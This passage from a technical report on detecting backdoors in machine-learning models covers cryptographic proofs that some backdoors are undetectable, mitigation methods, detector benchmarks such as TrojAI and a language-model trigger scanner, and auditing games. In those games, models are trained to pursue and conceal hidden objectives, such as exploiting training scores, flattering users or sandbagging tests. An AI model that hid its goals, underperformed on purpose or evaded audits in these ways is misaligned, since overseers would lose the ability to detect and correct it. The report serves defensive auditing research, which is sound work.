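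$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) \text{ reports}] - \Pr[A(h) \text{ reports}]\big| \;\text{ is negligible.}$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter $n$, such as the key length. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over every polynomial in $n$. Cryptographers call this relation between $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ computational indistinguishability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are indistinguishable to every efficient test with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if they are indistinguishable even to efficient tests that receive every weight.

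The definition makes the audit sensitivity $s$, its first probability, practically equal to the rate of false alarms, its second. An auditor who never raises a false alarm therefore detects practically no backdoored models, and one who flags 5 per cent of honestly trained models also flags about 5 per cent of backdoored ones. In both cases, a clean report is no evidence against a backdoor.

### The three theorems

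| Model | What the test can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs only | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Continuous learning with errors is hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. In the first theorem, the backdoored classifier gives the same output as the original on every input except those that contain a valid signature. A tester who sees only outputs can therefore detect the backdoor only by submitting such an input, which would require her to forge a signature.

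The input has to be long enough to hold a signature. If each of the 30 fields on a loan form could carry only one hidden bit, there would be about a billion combinations, and an auditor with a fast computer could try them all. One bit in each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image gives 3,072 bits, which have far too many combinations to search.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that this backdoor is non-replicable, which means seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. An investigator who collected a hundred applications that Snoogle had "cleaned" would be no better able to produce another.

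An auditor who can read the weights is in a better position. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature check remains explicit in the weights and is easy to find there. She still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor, so she would have to argue from the mechanism alone. Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change under further training by gradient descent. They do not claim that such a network would look ordinary to someone who inspected it.

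The other two theorems hold even against an auditor who has the weights and the training data. They cover models with a single hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Only the final layer learns from data. With random Fourier features, the classifier is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and the $w_i$ are learned. The malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, replacing the $g_i$ with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the decision on almost any input with a small change.

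To find the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives many random points $y$, each paired with a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The solver must determine whether the $z$ values are also random or each is the fractional part of $\gamma\,(y \cdot s)$ plus a small error, where $s$ is a secret direction and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Earlier work showed that this is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on this lattice problem being hard.

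The proof shows that a program that detects these backdoors could also detect a pattern in a batch of numbers of unknown origin. Someone could use the numbers as the hidden weights, train the final layer in the usual way and run the detector on the result. The detector's output would show whether the numbers contained the pattern. An efficient detector would therefore break an assumption cryptographers already rely on, that no efficient program can detect this pattern.

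The third theorem works in the same way for ReLU units, which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction that involves only a few of the input features. Finding such a direction is the sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem. This problem is assumed to be hard because of a conjecture about random graphs in which each pair of $n$ points is linked with probability one half. The conjecture is that no efficient program can tell whether someone has added a fully linked group much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. This backdoor can only push decisions towards "yes", which would be enough for someone who sells loan approvals.

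Both of these backdoors are replicable, meaning that an investigator who compared a single triggered application with its original version could trigger the backdoor on other applications.

### Certifying robustness

Suppose a training algorithm always produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that algorithm's output, someone can fool the backdoored classifiers on every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier that never approves a vulnerable classifier must reject the backdoored ones. It must also reject nearly all the robust ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

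Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certification, and they extend the argument to any present or future robust training algorithm. The signature theorem supports their claim for an auditor with black-box access. She cannot certify the model as delivered, whatever the algorithm, if the limit on input changes leaves room for a signature.

With white-box access, robustness certificates can also expose a backdoor. The certificates for the small network on the RobustBench leaderboard depend on its weights. If the trainer had planted a backdoor that could change the label of every image through alterations within the certified limit, no image would have had a certificate, and an auditor would have noticed immediately. So if a training method reliably produces models with proofs that an auditor can check efficiently, a backdoor that breaks those proofs cannot be white-box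 undetectable. The roadblock remains for models without such proofs, including the leaderboard's most accurate entries.

### From the theorems to an audit

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For that to be true of a particular audit, four premises have to hold:

1. The trainer is malicious.
2. One of the theorems covers the model and the auditor's kind of access.
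3. The auditor can run only efficient computations.
4. The auditor has to detect the backdoor, and making it harmless would not be enough.

Premise 1 is true of Snoogle but not of a lender that trains its own model on data from a dishonest supplier. In the theorems, the attacker controls the training procedure or at least its random numbers. An attacker who can only poison data controls less. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that poisoning alone probably cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, because of spectral defences, which look for the statistical trace that poisoned examples leave in a model's activations. They base this remark on existing tools and do not prove it.

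Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers a proof that a secret key gives a poisoner no lasting advantage over a defender who has equally many examples labelled by the same secret rule. When a model learns to react to the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, the training has in effect learned the rule. The defender can run the same training on their own examples and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails.

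Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule about sequences of numbers. One rule asked whether the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. The other rule came from a family that cryptographers consider hard to learn. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but on new sequences both sides' models did no better than chance.

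The result helps an investigator more than an auditor, because the defender in the proof starts with labelled triggers and tries to reconstruct the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key instead of relying on the labels. In one experiment, Kaneko had the defender use an existing search tool to generate trigger examples from the model. This worked for triggers that required up to eight phrases at once, but with ten phrases most runs failed. The tool searched for inputs that produced the malicious response, so, like CodeTracer, it helps only once someone knows what the bad output looks like.

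An honest trainer may also be at risk if someone else supplies the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a precedent from cryptography, where researchers discovered a possible backdoor in the random number generator Dual EC DRBG after it had become part of a US standard. Verified training, in which the trainer proves that it followed the agreed procedure, would have to cover the source of the random numbers as well as the data and code.

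### Which models the theorems cover

Premise 2 holds for every classifier with long enough inputs when the auditor has only black-box access. A black-box audit therefore provides no protection against a malicious trainer who uses the signature method.

White-box auditors have much less reason to worry about these theorems. The two white-box theorems require a hidden layer whose weights stay as the trainer first sampled them, but developers of modern networks adjust the weights in every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the known random distribution of the weights gives detection a natural baseline that an ordinary trained network lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training.

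The secret key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for random Fourier features, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An ordinary robustness test could therefore show that the classifier is vulnerable, but it would not reveal tampering, because the honest version would be equally vulnerable.

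Later work has extended the theorems, but each extension has restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. Its backdoors are white-box undetectable, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in the comparison have to contain obfuscated circuits, and that the method is far from practical. A bank could refuse to accept a model in that form. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe two recent constructions for more realistic image classifiers. One relies on sparse PCA, and the other has only experimental evidence that it survives several defences.

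Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers deep networks in which the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer again tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor makes the network give almost the same output for two different inputs, which could cause a false match in a system that compares faces or documents. Under standard assumptions, no one without the key can feasibly find pairs whose outputs are as close.

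These backdoors cover some of the ways a malicious developer could tamper with a modern model, but none of the theorems here applies to a large network trained in the usual way and delivered with readable weights. Backdoors in such networks may still be hard to find, and the success rates of real detectors have to be measured by experiment.

### How much computing power would help

Premise 3 is true of every real auditor, but it depends on two unstated assumptions. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because long efforts to solve them have failed. A solution would endanger much of the world's encryption as well as these backdoors. The guarantees also concern problems whose size grows without limit. They mean little for a loan model with 30 input features, because computers can easily solve lattice problems in 30 dimensions.

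Bogdanov and colleagues proved that more computing power would hardly help the auditor. If the first layer compresses $n$ input values to $m$, no test, however long it runs, can separate honest from backdoored models with an advantage larger than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million values to 100, this limit is about 1 per cent. An auditor with unlimited time could find pairs of inputs that the network confuses, but she would find them in honest networks too. The malicious trainer differs from the honest one only in knowing such pairs without having to search.

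### Checking inputs while the model is in use

The theorems concern an auditor who has a model but no suspicious input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an easier task, in which the defender sees one input and must decide whether it is the trigger.

They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from an agreed class.
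2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

Step 2 makes defence possible because it stops the attacker from choosing the trigger. If he could choose it, he could start with a function that already contained a backdoor and move that backdoor, and the defender might have no way to detect it. Because of this restriction, the results cover the case where Snoogle wants to favour one customer who turns up by chance and submits an unaltered application, but not its profile-cleaning service, where Snoogle designs the applications itself.

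With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. Linear classifiers with 30 features and an adjustable threshold have a VC dimension of 31. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is about 0.00003 and the defender almost always wins. For a class with a VC dimension in the millions, she may do no better than guess.

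The defender wins by learning the function again without the backdoor. The defender takes random inputs labelled by the suspect model, splits them into many small batches, and uses each batch to predict the label of the input in question. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a batch of about 200,000 has at least an 80% chance of containing no affected inputs. The defender rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect model.

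This strategy can take far too long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever there is an efficient way to learn the class from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence works for all logical circuits of moderate size if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so the same limit applies to them.

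For some models, a defender can do better by looking at how the model reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and every combination of answers is equally likely. Fewer than one input in 1,000 then reaches a leaf 20 or more questions down. But if a backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in a trillion, its trigger nearly always reaches a leaf at least that deep. The defender only has to count the questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues prove this for trees with uniformly random inputs, and suspect that similar shortcuts exist for related kinds of model.

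This kind of check has to run each time someone uses the model, so a lender could not replace it with a single audit before release.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Premise 4 is the easiest to question, because a bank mainly wants its loan decisions to be right. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of each input, much as in randomised smoothing. If the model's score lies between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged score $\bar{h}$ satisfies

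$$|\bar{h}(x) - \bar{h}(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This holds for any model, including one that a malicious trainer designed. If Snoogle's changes have length 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 15 guarantees that they move the score by no more than 0.26.

So much noise may ruin the classifier's accuracy. The proof that the averaged model remains accurate assumes that the true answer changes slowly as the input changes and that inputs are evenly spread over some region. The bank can at least test the averaged model's accuracy on its own records.

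It cannot test whether it has chosen enough noise, because that depends on how large Snoogle's changes are. If Snoogle knows $\sigma$, Snoogle can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that noise does not help against a trainer who targets a particular person. The trainer can corrupt the model's answers for every application close to that person's, so the averaged score is smooth but still wrong.

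They propose instead to query the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. They compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ (keeping only the remainder after division by $n$) and gives a wrong answer for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. Each attempt uses three random-looking queries and fails less than half the time, so the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly correct, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

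Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to machine learning in two ways, both of which need only black-box access:

| | Global mitigation | Local mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A complete clean model | A clean answer for one input |
| Assumption about the true labels | Close to a "Fourier-heavy" function | Close to a linear or polynomial function |
| Guarantee | The clean model's distribution hardly depends on the suspect model | The answer changes by at most a small amount whatever the suspect model was |

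A Fourier-heavy function is a yes-or-no function that has large components among certain simple patterns in its inputs. Examples are shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input variables. For local mitigation, the defender runs the model on several random inputs. Each looks like an ordinary input on its own, so a backdoor that affects few inputs probably does not affect it. But the inputs are related so that, if the true function is nearly linear, the model's outputs together determine the answer for the original input.

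All of these assumptions are about how the true answers depend on the inputs. In the loan case, that means how repayment depends on an applicant's circumstances, and Snoogle cannot change that relationship. The attacker here can choose the input but not the distribution or the true labels. This is the reverse of the game of Christiano and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses the distribution and the input is drawn at random.

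Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no secure method can work for every distribution, so some such assumption is unavoidable. An auditor would have to judge whether repayment is close to linear, and she could not learn this by inspecting Snoogle's model. A practical objection is that if the true function is that simple, the bank might do just as well by fitting a simple model itself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues accept that a method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training from scratch, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real systems.

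## How often detectors and auditors find planted faults

An audit's sensitivity is the share of faulty systems in which it finds the fault. Calculating it requires knowing which systems are faulty, and nobody has such a list for models on the market. Researchers therefore plant faults themselves. They train some models with a backdoor or another hidden behaviour and, in the better designs, others without one. They then give the models to an auditor or detection program without revealing which are which, and count the correct answers.

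The false-alarm rate is the probability that the audit reports a fault of a given kind when there is none. Measuring it requires the models without a planted fault. The first section's formula for a passed audit assumed that this rate was zero, but real detectors raise false alarms.

### What the two rates imply

Let $p$ be the probability of a fault before the audit, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

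$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}, \qquad P(\text{fault} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The table shows the expected results for 10,000 models if 1 per cent of them are faulty, the sensitivity is 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty models | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 sound models | 495 | 9,405 |

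A clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent (20 in 9,425). An alarm raises it to about 14 per cent (80 in 575), so roughly six alarms in seven are false. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look at the model but not an accusation against its developer. If faulty and sound models triggered alarms at the same rate, as they practically do for backdoors that no efficient test can detect, neither result would change the probability.

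A planted-fault test measures $s$ and $f$ but not $p$, because the researchers choose what share of the tested models have faults.

The number of planted faults limits how much a good score can prove. If an auditor finds 20 out of 20, the calculation behind the $3/n$ bound gives 95 per cent confidence that the auditor's sensitivity is above about 86 per cent. The auditor would have to find 59 out of 59 to support a sensitivity above 95 per cent at the same confidence.

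A detection rate applies only to the kinds of faults the researchers planted. A test with 20 different triggers supports a broader claim than a test with one trigger planted in 20 models, but neither measures how well the auditor finds wrong labels.

### The TrojAI programme

From 2020, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a series of planted-fault tests called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final findings. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models withheld from the teams. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models.

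The detectors received finished models and generally had no access to the original training data, because many organisations buy or download models that others have trained. The teams used two main methods:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor also has reference models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint.
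- Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

Neither method transferred easily from one kind of model to another. Detectors built for images often failed on text and took the teams a lot of work to adapt. For large language models, Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

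A detector's score also depends on which backdoors the organisers allow into the test. In the April 2024 round, a poisoned language model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A less reliable backdoor could still help an attacker who can try repeatedly. It may also be harder to find, because it needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces.

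The false-alarm rate is ambiguous too, because models can develop similar weaknesses without any tampering. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and give the example of a model that learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. If a detector flagged such a model in a test, the result would count as a false alarm, although a buyer would probably want to know about the weakness.

The same method's results can also vary widely between backdoors in a single model. In a 2024 competition, researchers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier, and competitors tried to reconstruct pictures of the triggers. A hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time. One TrojAI team's entry came second on average. From its pictures, 92 per cent of people recognised a clownfish patch, 45 per cent a green star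 and 17 per cent a strawberry. For four triggers that altered the style of the image, the figures ranged from 5 to 27 per cent. The team had designed its method for patches, and the competitors knew 12 of the 16 triggers in advance.

Reese and colleagues also report an experiment on 40 backdoored language models. For each backdoor, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise when the backdoor was active. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.998 when the malicious output had directly followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

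These scores do not measure an audit's sensitivity, because the researchers trained the probes on inputs containing the trigger. An auditor who had such inputs would already have found the backdoor.

### Scanning open-weight language models

Microsoft researchers have developed a scanner that needs only the model's files. It requires no training data, clean examples or reference models. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, it exploits the fact that language models memorise some of the text they learn from. It works in four steps:

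1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that recur in this text.
3. It places each string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs that it is a trigger. The model pays little attention to the string while reading the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
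4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

In the main test, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. All the backdoored models repeated a hostile sentence whenever the input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The 88 per cent is therefore the detection rate for one backdoor, planted in models of different sizes and trained by different methods. In a second test, the scanner detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

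None of the 13 clean models triggered an alarm, but this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. At that rate, if 1 per cent of models had this backdoor, a model that triggered an alarm would have only about a 4 per cent chance of having it. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, the chance would be 47 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without an alarm.

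The scanner missed five of the 41 models, either because it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or because the trigger did not rank in the top ten. It can run without a description of the malicious output, but its last step depends on the kind of behaviour. The researchers measured how similar the answers were to detect the repeated sentence, and counted security flaws to detect the insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made a model favour one company's products would require another measure.

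Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. Microsoft's scanner could also score lower on someone else's test set. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. It warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other types and cannot examine models available only through an interface.

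*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports testing the first step on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it does not prove that the full scanner would fail. But the second step looks for a recurring fixed string, and a trigger that can take many forms may never produce one.

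The scanner benefits because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But the models that Souly and colleagues trained still refused harmful requests when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model so that its backdoor activates only on the exact trigger.

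A scan of the weights alone has also done well on ordinary backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranked every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary of two small language models by a statistic computed from their weights. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 backdoors, which supports a success rate above about 81 per cent for backdoors like these. In eight models trained with a penalty to evade the scan, the trigger no longer topped the overall ranking, although it still ranked first in at least one part of each model. Since any ranking has a top entry, an auditor also needs a way to tell when a model has no trigger.

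Auditors who know what a backdoor does can still fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the malicious behaviour and searched for triggers that were ideas, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Outside such tests, planted faults have escaped both data screening and later audits. Banerjee and Aarne report a DeepSeek R1 backdoor that reached a released model.

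### Comparing a provider's model with reference models

An auditor who knows how a model should have been trained can train uncorrupted versions of it for comparison. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer-protection authority pose as a customer, give a training company a clean dataset and a training recipe, and then check whether the company has added a backdoor to the resulting image classifier.

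The authority cannot just compare weights, because honest training gives slightly different results each time. Instead, it trains a small pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models, fewer than 30 in all. It measures how much the company's model differs in behavior from each clean one and takes the median. If the median is above a threshold, the authority classifies the company's model as poisoned.

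The method is designed for semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a natural but unexpected kind of image, such as one showing a particular landmark. These images may share no pixel pattern for trigger inversion to recover. In the most reliable version, the authority asks the company to use adversarial training and compares the models on inputs generated from the models themselves, so it needs the model's weights as well as the clean data and the recipe. Berta and colleagues report that this version often separated clean and poisoned models completely.

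The authority chooses the threshold that maximises sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. This gives missed faults and false alarms equal weight, which is a poor choice when faults are rare. A threshold with 80 per cent sensitivity and 5 per cent false alarms scores 0.75, while one with 60 per cent sensitivity and 0.5 per cent false alarms scores about 0.6. But if 1 per cent of models are faulty, about 14 per cent of alarms are correct at the first threshold and 55 per cent at the second.

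The scheme also tests only the model the company trains for the authority. A dishonest company that recognised the mystery shopper could train that model honestly and keep poisoning its other customers' models.

Other detectors need much less clean data and no reference models. Arazzi and Nocera (*LoRA as Oracle*, 2026) attach a small add-on to an image classifier and fine-tune the add-on towards each class in turn. If a backdoor already leads to a class, the model should need only a small adjustment. One version of the test uses a few clean images, and the other generates its own.

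In 89 backdoored models, the two versions of the method named the same class 62 times, and in 61 of these cases it was the class the attacker had chosen. They disagreed on the other 27 models, and the attacker's class was among the roughly two candidates in 17 of them. An auditor can therefore be more confident in the answer when the two versions agree. But because all 89 models had a backdoor, the figures don't show how often the method would raise an alarm about a clean model. The attackers had also poisoned a fifth of the training data, a far larger share than in the language-model experiments, where a few hundred documents were enough.

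### A black-box check of each answer

Companies also use language models as classifiers, for example to moderate posts or sort customer requests. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tests an auditor who can only query such a model. The auditor has 256 clean examples and asks for a short reason with each label. If a trigger makes the model label a hostile film review positive, the reason it gives may mention enjoyment that the review doesn't express.

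Their main method measures how closely the reason matches the words of the input. The auditor computes this score for the clean examples and sets a separate threshold for each label, so that about 5 per cent of clean inputs fall outside it. Any new input outside the threshold goes to a human reviewer.

Liu and Zou tested this method on two 7-billion-parameter language models, using five datasets and four common types of backdoor attack, and it did better than every detector they compared it with. But the attackers in these tests had not prepared for the method. When an attacker also trained the model to give convincing reasons, the method performed worse, and a more elaborate check, in which the model classified its quoted evidence separately, recovered only part of the loss.

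With four labels, 256 examples provide about 64 per label, so each threshold depends on the three or so most unusual clean examples. The actual false-alarm rate could differ noticeably from 5 per cent. Even at exactly 5 per cent, a service that handles 10,000 clean messages a day would send 500 for review.

This check, like the one on individual inputs that Christiano and colleagues studied, has to run while the model is in use. It doesn't help in a pre-release audit unless the auditor happens to submit the trigger.

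### Auditing games

Some hidden faults have no trigger phrase. A model might subtly favour one country in policy discussions, or pursue a goal that its training rewarded by mistake. Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can find such faults. They train a model to have one, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

In a game that Anthropic researchers reported in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. The researchers had trained the model to pursue this objective and conceal it. Even if the teams had been equally skilled and had used the same tools, three successes in four would support only the conclusion that the success rate for that one model is above about 25 per cent. The same people cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

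In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could run the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of another model, Llama 3.3 70B. One version always flattered the user, one subtly favoured Russia's interests, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, either using only answers that concealed it or also penalising answers that disclosed it. This produced $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

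The auditing model investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The table gives the average success rates for some of the tools, each added to ordinary chat.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
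| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor chose, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. This does not necessarily contradict the argument of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient, because the auditing model had limited time and extra tools sometimes distracted it. The honesty adjustment, for example, made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. All 14 behaviours appear in ordinary answers if the auditor asks the right question, which is not true of a backdoor with a rare trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which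 black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

White-box tools did help with some models. One version of the model criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the auditor discovered this in only one of 16 runs when using ordinary chat. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into interpretable features, raised the number to eight. A black-box tool with a helper raised it to 15.

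The auditor did not always use the evidence and tools available to it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a helper, the auditor never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable auditing models may make better use of such tools.

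Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average across all tools was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. For this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents, so testing it only on those models would have greatly overestimated it.

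AuditBench measures sensitivity but not false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The auditor had to make ten guesses in every run, so it would also have made ten about a model with no planted behaviour. A run could succeed even if nine of the guesses were wrong, but in a real audit somebody would have to investigate all ten.

### Never-poisoned controls

After an alarm, a developer may try to remove the suspected backdoor. In the example with 10,000 models, 495 of the 575 flagged models had no backdoor, so the effect of a repair on such models matters. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this effect for eight defences. They trained a twin for each poisoned image classifier, with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poisoned images, and applied the same defence to both. Any accuracy the twin loses cannot result from removing a backdoor.

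The twins contained up to ten poisoned images, because the benchmark software does not accept zero. Xu and colleagues therefore used a twin only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5 per cent of the time.

Against a standard attack called BadNets, seven of the eight defences lowered the twins' accuracy by an average of 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points. The eighth ruined most of the twins. One of the seven, Neural Cleanse, changes a model only if its built-in detector raises an alarm. When Xu and colleagues forced it to repair twins anyway, the twins' accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

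Researchers without twins for comparison had misjudged some of these losses of accuracy. In BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, three of the 16 attacks came with a training schedule that never reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. The poisoned models therefore started with unusually low accuracy. Fine-tuning them as a defence raised their accuracy, which the benchmark recorded as a gain. Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule and measured how much accuracy three defences removed from the twins on average.

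| Attack | Learning rate never reduced | Learning rate reduced |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | gain of 1.84 points | loss of 0.78 points |
| BadNets | gain of 2.08 points | loss of 0.50 points |

The schedule thus determined whether the defences seemed to help or harm a model. It did not affect how they ranked against the same attack, because they all started from the same poisoned model.

Tests of detectors need the same kind of control. Researchers often plant a fault by fine-tuning an existing model, and the fine-tuning itself leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these traces may make their models easier to audit than ones in which a bad behaviour developed gradually. If the clean models in a test have not been fine-tuned, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising fine-tuning instead of faults. It would then flag every model that a customer had harmlessly fine-tuned.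 Researchers can check for this by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on the same number of harmless examples and running the detector on both models.

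## What laws, standards and current audits require

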